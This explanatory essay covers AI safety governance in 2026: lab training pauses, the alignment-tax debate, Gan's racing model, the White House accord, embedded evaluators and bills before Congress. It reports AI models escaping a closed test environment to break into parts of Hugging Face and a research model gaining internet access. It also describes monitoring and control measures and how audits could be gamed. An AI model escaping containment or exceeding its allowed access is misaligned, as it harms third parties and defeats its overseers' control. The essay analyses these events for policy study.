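In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This is what the racing view would predict, since a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is the hardest kind for a competitor to keep. But later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed themselves down without waiting for the rest of the industry, which a simple version of that view would not predict.

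OpenAI went first, announcing in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Many jobs stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The pause followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive an alert about a model's behaviour have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must stop the run.

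The extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing power that development required, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In Byrnes's terms, that is the alignment tax for this one precaution, not counting the delay. OpenAI chose to accept it, although it is well above the 1% that Byrnes thought every organisation might accept.

OpenAI paused a second time from 20 September to 1 October. It stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. Internet access falls under the resources dial in Byrnes's 2021 post, and OpenAI turned that dial to the safe end.

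These points count in favour of self-interest. OpenAI accepted delays and a continuing expense while its competitors were free to carry on. But it did so after its models had got out of their test environment or onto the internet, so the episodes are better evidence that companies respond to failures than that they prevent them. The failures also happened during training and testing, before any customer could have refused to buy the product. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that most of the danger, and most of the market discipline, will come later, when companies put AI to use.

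Anthropic's delay in November is a better test of prevention. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted this. The median estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

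Amodei's essay also suggests how much longer a willing company might wait before using a new model for AI research if its rivals had to wait too. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei proposed a law that would make all frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The two rules don't cover exactly the same models, but the proposed legal wait is at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one.

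## What could hold the dial at the safe end?

A legal waiting period is one way to fill in the item that Byrnes left blank. Koen Holtman, commenting under the post, told Byrnes to look harder at that item. Holtman agreed that tradeoff dials are inevitable, and that it is useless to look only for safety mechanisms that selfish owners would use voluntarily during an arms race. But he rejected "the lower the better" as a rule for the alignment tax. He argued that people who work on governance want dials that a law or an agreement between governments can force developers to use. The most useful dials are those that outsiders can check most easily, because nobody can punish a developer for choosing the unsafe end without first noticing it. The burden on the developer mattered less to him, partly because selfish people complain about any rule.

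Byrnes agreed about checking and added it to the post, but he thought the size of the alignment tax still mattered. He compared it to ordinary taxes, which governments already enforce. More people will pay a 0.1% tax than an 80% one, because evading a tax can mean hiring lawyers, risking prison, or moving to "a barge in the middle of the ocean", and avoiding 0.1% isn't worth that trouble. He also thought that watertight enforcement is practically nonexistent and that AGI research would be especially hard to police, because people could do it in a basement or a secret military base, and billions of graphics chips are already scattered around the world.

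The two positions fit into one inequality. A developer that cares only about its own costs will comply if

*T* < *E* + *qF*,

where *T* is the cost of the safe setting, *E* is the cost of hiding an unsafe one, *q* is the chance that inspectors catch it, and *F* is the penalty. Suppose that *E* is $2 million and *F* is $40 million. If *q* is 25%, the developer will accept any tax below $12 million, but if *q* is 5%, it will accept only a tax below $4 million. Holtman wanted to raise *q*, and Byrnes wanted to lower *T* as well. In a race, *T* includes the lost chance of winning, which could be larger than any fine a company is able to pay.

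Holtman replied that he and Byrnes did not fundamentally disagree. He still disliked the word "tax", because in American and British politics people call a measure a tax when they want to stop it and enforcement when they want it to happen. He thought Byrnes was weakening his own case by choosing that word. But he accepted that people will try to escape enforcement that is too heavy, and he called the level of enforcement another of the dials that "stink".

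### Who is asking for safety

In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris argues that how much the burden of safety measures matters depends on why a developer adopts them. It matters most for developers who are rushed by a competitor. It also matters for those who don't share safety researchers' concerns and will accept only a fixed burden, for instance to keep valuable employees from quitting. Those employees can then ask for whatever reduces risk most within that limit, and because they work at the company, they can see whether it keeps its word.

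Regulators and the public are in a weaker position. Lawmakers must choose measures in advance, partly by what outsiders can verify, and companies will lobby to change them. A measure that people can understand and check may therefore be the better one to demand, even if it offers less safety for its cost. So Holtman's ranking of enforcement above cost applies best when the pressure comes from outside the company.

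A law could cap the yearly chance of an AI takeover instead of prescribing safety measures in advance, and each company could then look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Shlegeris thinks this is implausible. He expects companies to run risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and he thinks governments that agreed with him would do something far more drastic than set a cap. He would almost certainly doubt an official risk assessment that a company passed.

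### Could an outsider check the four dials?

Holtman and Byrnes did not apply the auditability test to each of the post's four dials, so any answer about whether a particular dial passes is an inference from how its settings work.

Testing leaves records that let an inspector see how long a developer tested and what it found, and the inspector can rerun some of the tests. The records are much more useful if staff make them during testing, as Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion piece about an earlier version of one of the bills now before Congress. An inspector would find it harder to tell from the records whether the tests were good. A minimum wait between the end of training and first use would be easier to check than a duty to test adequately, though a developer could spend the wait running poor tests.

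Keeping humans in the loop produces approval logs, which can show who approved a plan and how long they took. If one reviewer approved 300 long plans in an hour, that reviewer wasn't reading them. But someone who spends an hour on a single plan may still not understand it. An inspector could slip harmful plans into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject.

Access to resources looks easiest to check, because it depends on physical equipment and on accounts that keep records. An inspector can trace network connections, measure computing use and try to reach the internet from inside the system. Reading the developer's policy would not be enough, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be closed. The inspector could still miss undeclared computers.

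Conservatism about laws and customs looks hardest to audit. An auditor can count how many of a fixed set of requests a model refuses, but the developer can train the model on similar requests. A high count may also only mean that the model refuses harmless requests. In borderline cases, the auditor would have to decide what the spirit of a law requires, which lawyers dispute. If the AGI keeps learning as it runs, as Byrnes expects, its caution could change after the audit.

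The easiest dial to audit is an AGI's access, which limits the damage it can do, and the hardest is its judgement about what to do. Rules that rely on audits will therefore probably lead developers to work on access and neglect judgement.

### A limit on speed

Thorough inspections of safety work could also fail to slow the race. This is a central result of Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, devotes another 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge grows every month and makes all later systems less dangerous.

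A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning it.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Three labs race, each with 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One lab holds back | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
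| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months. Under a common rule with no limit on delay, they take 69.

The difference comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for another month of delay. Gan measures this as a cut in cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. If the labs decide together, they accept the month when it lowers cumulative hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A racing lab accepts it only if the cut is at least

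*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *κ* = 0.075 is the effect of a one-month lead on the odds of winning, and *π* = 0.5 is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, 33 times what the labs would demand together. The 0.75% is three times *r* because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The 7.5% comes from each lab's chance to take the prize from the other two, although one of the three will win it no matter how slowly they all go.

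When one lab holds back alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and industry-wide risk falls 27% as much as it would if the same limit bound all three labs. When every lab raises its safety share to 25%, risk falls, but the labs also speed up, which is another case of risk compensation. In that scenario they leave no computing power for customers, because they earn nothing from customers during the model's takeoff period. Real companies need that income, so the model probably overestimates how much they would speed up.

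All these numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set *κ* so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on capability. The table's first row is therefore an input, and the other rows depend on it. If a lead is worth half as much, racing labs spend only 8% on capability and the risk is 49%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, a much smaller gain.

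The assumption about safety knowledge matters even more. If time brought no new safety knowledge, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even labs acting together would not choose to slow down. The common rule also maximises the labs' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's losses. The claim that one lab's restraint does much less than a rule for all labs is more believable than any of the percentages.

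Gan found that labs would also slow down if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. Real labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever appeared, as could the optimists and desperate parents whom Byrnes worried about. A rule shared by all labs avoids this problem but needs inspection, since a lab that secretly broke it would gain a lead over those that obeyed.

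### What is in the blank so far

To do what Byrnes had in mind, a mechanism must let somebody see the dial's setting, let somebody enforce it, and bind every developer whose accident could harm the rest of the world. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence modestly helps with the first. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure those controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

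Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

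The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so the public may never learn where the dials are set. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to displease a client. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules on auditors, because careless audit firms can undercut careful ones. The writer's own firm might benefit from such rules, but the worry is reasonable.

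Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. But the accord covers only the companies that signed it and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

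Some enforcement is possible without the accord. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market until the company strengthened their security. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. But the government acted on finished models, and the lawsuit came after the break-in. The government's framework for evaluating models is voluntary and secret, so it is hard for outsiders to know what standard a company has met.

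Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord in giving outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

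These arrangements do best on visibility because assessors inside a company can check its approval logs and network access themselves. Anthropic compared its assessors to resident bank examiners. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. Their main power is to publish what they find, and they can examine only companies that let them in.

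Three proposals before the US Congress would add legal force, though none was law as of 4 December 2026. According to "The strongest AI bills yet", published that month by the AI policy outlet Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill, sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would keep most of their freedom to choose settings until the government moved to block a model.
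- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Outsiders can easily see a release, but OpenAI's failures in 2026 happened during training and testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

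Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to passing all three tests for American companies, and its power to limit the growth of capabilities most resembles Gan's common rule. Its liability provision could deter ordinary accidents, but Byrnes's doubts about insurance still apply to a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire takeoff period in Gan's race.

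Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a strong law. But Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation at the time of the accord.

Even a strong American law would not bind developers in other countries, and it would not easily reach the small groups that Byrnes expects to be able to build AGI. Evaluators stationed inside the largest AI companies would not see those groups' work.
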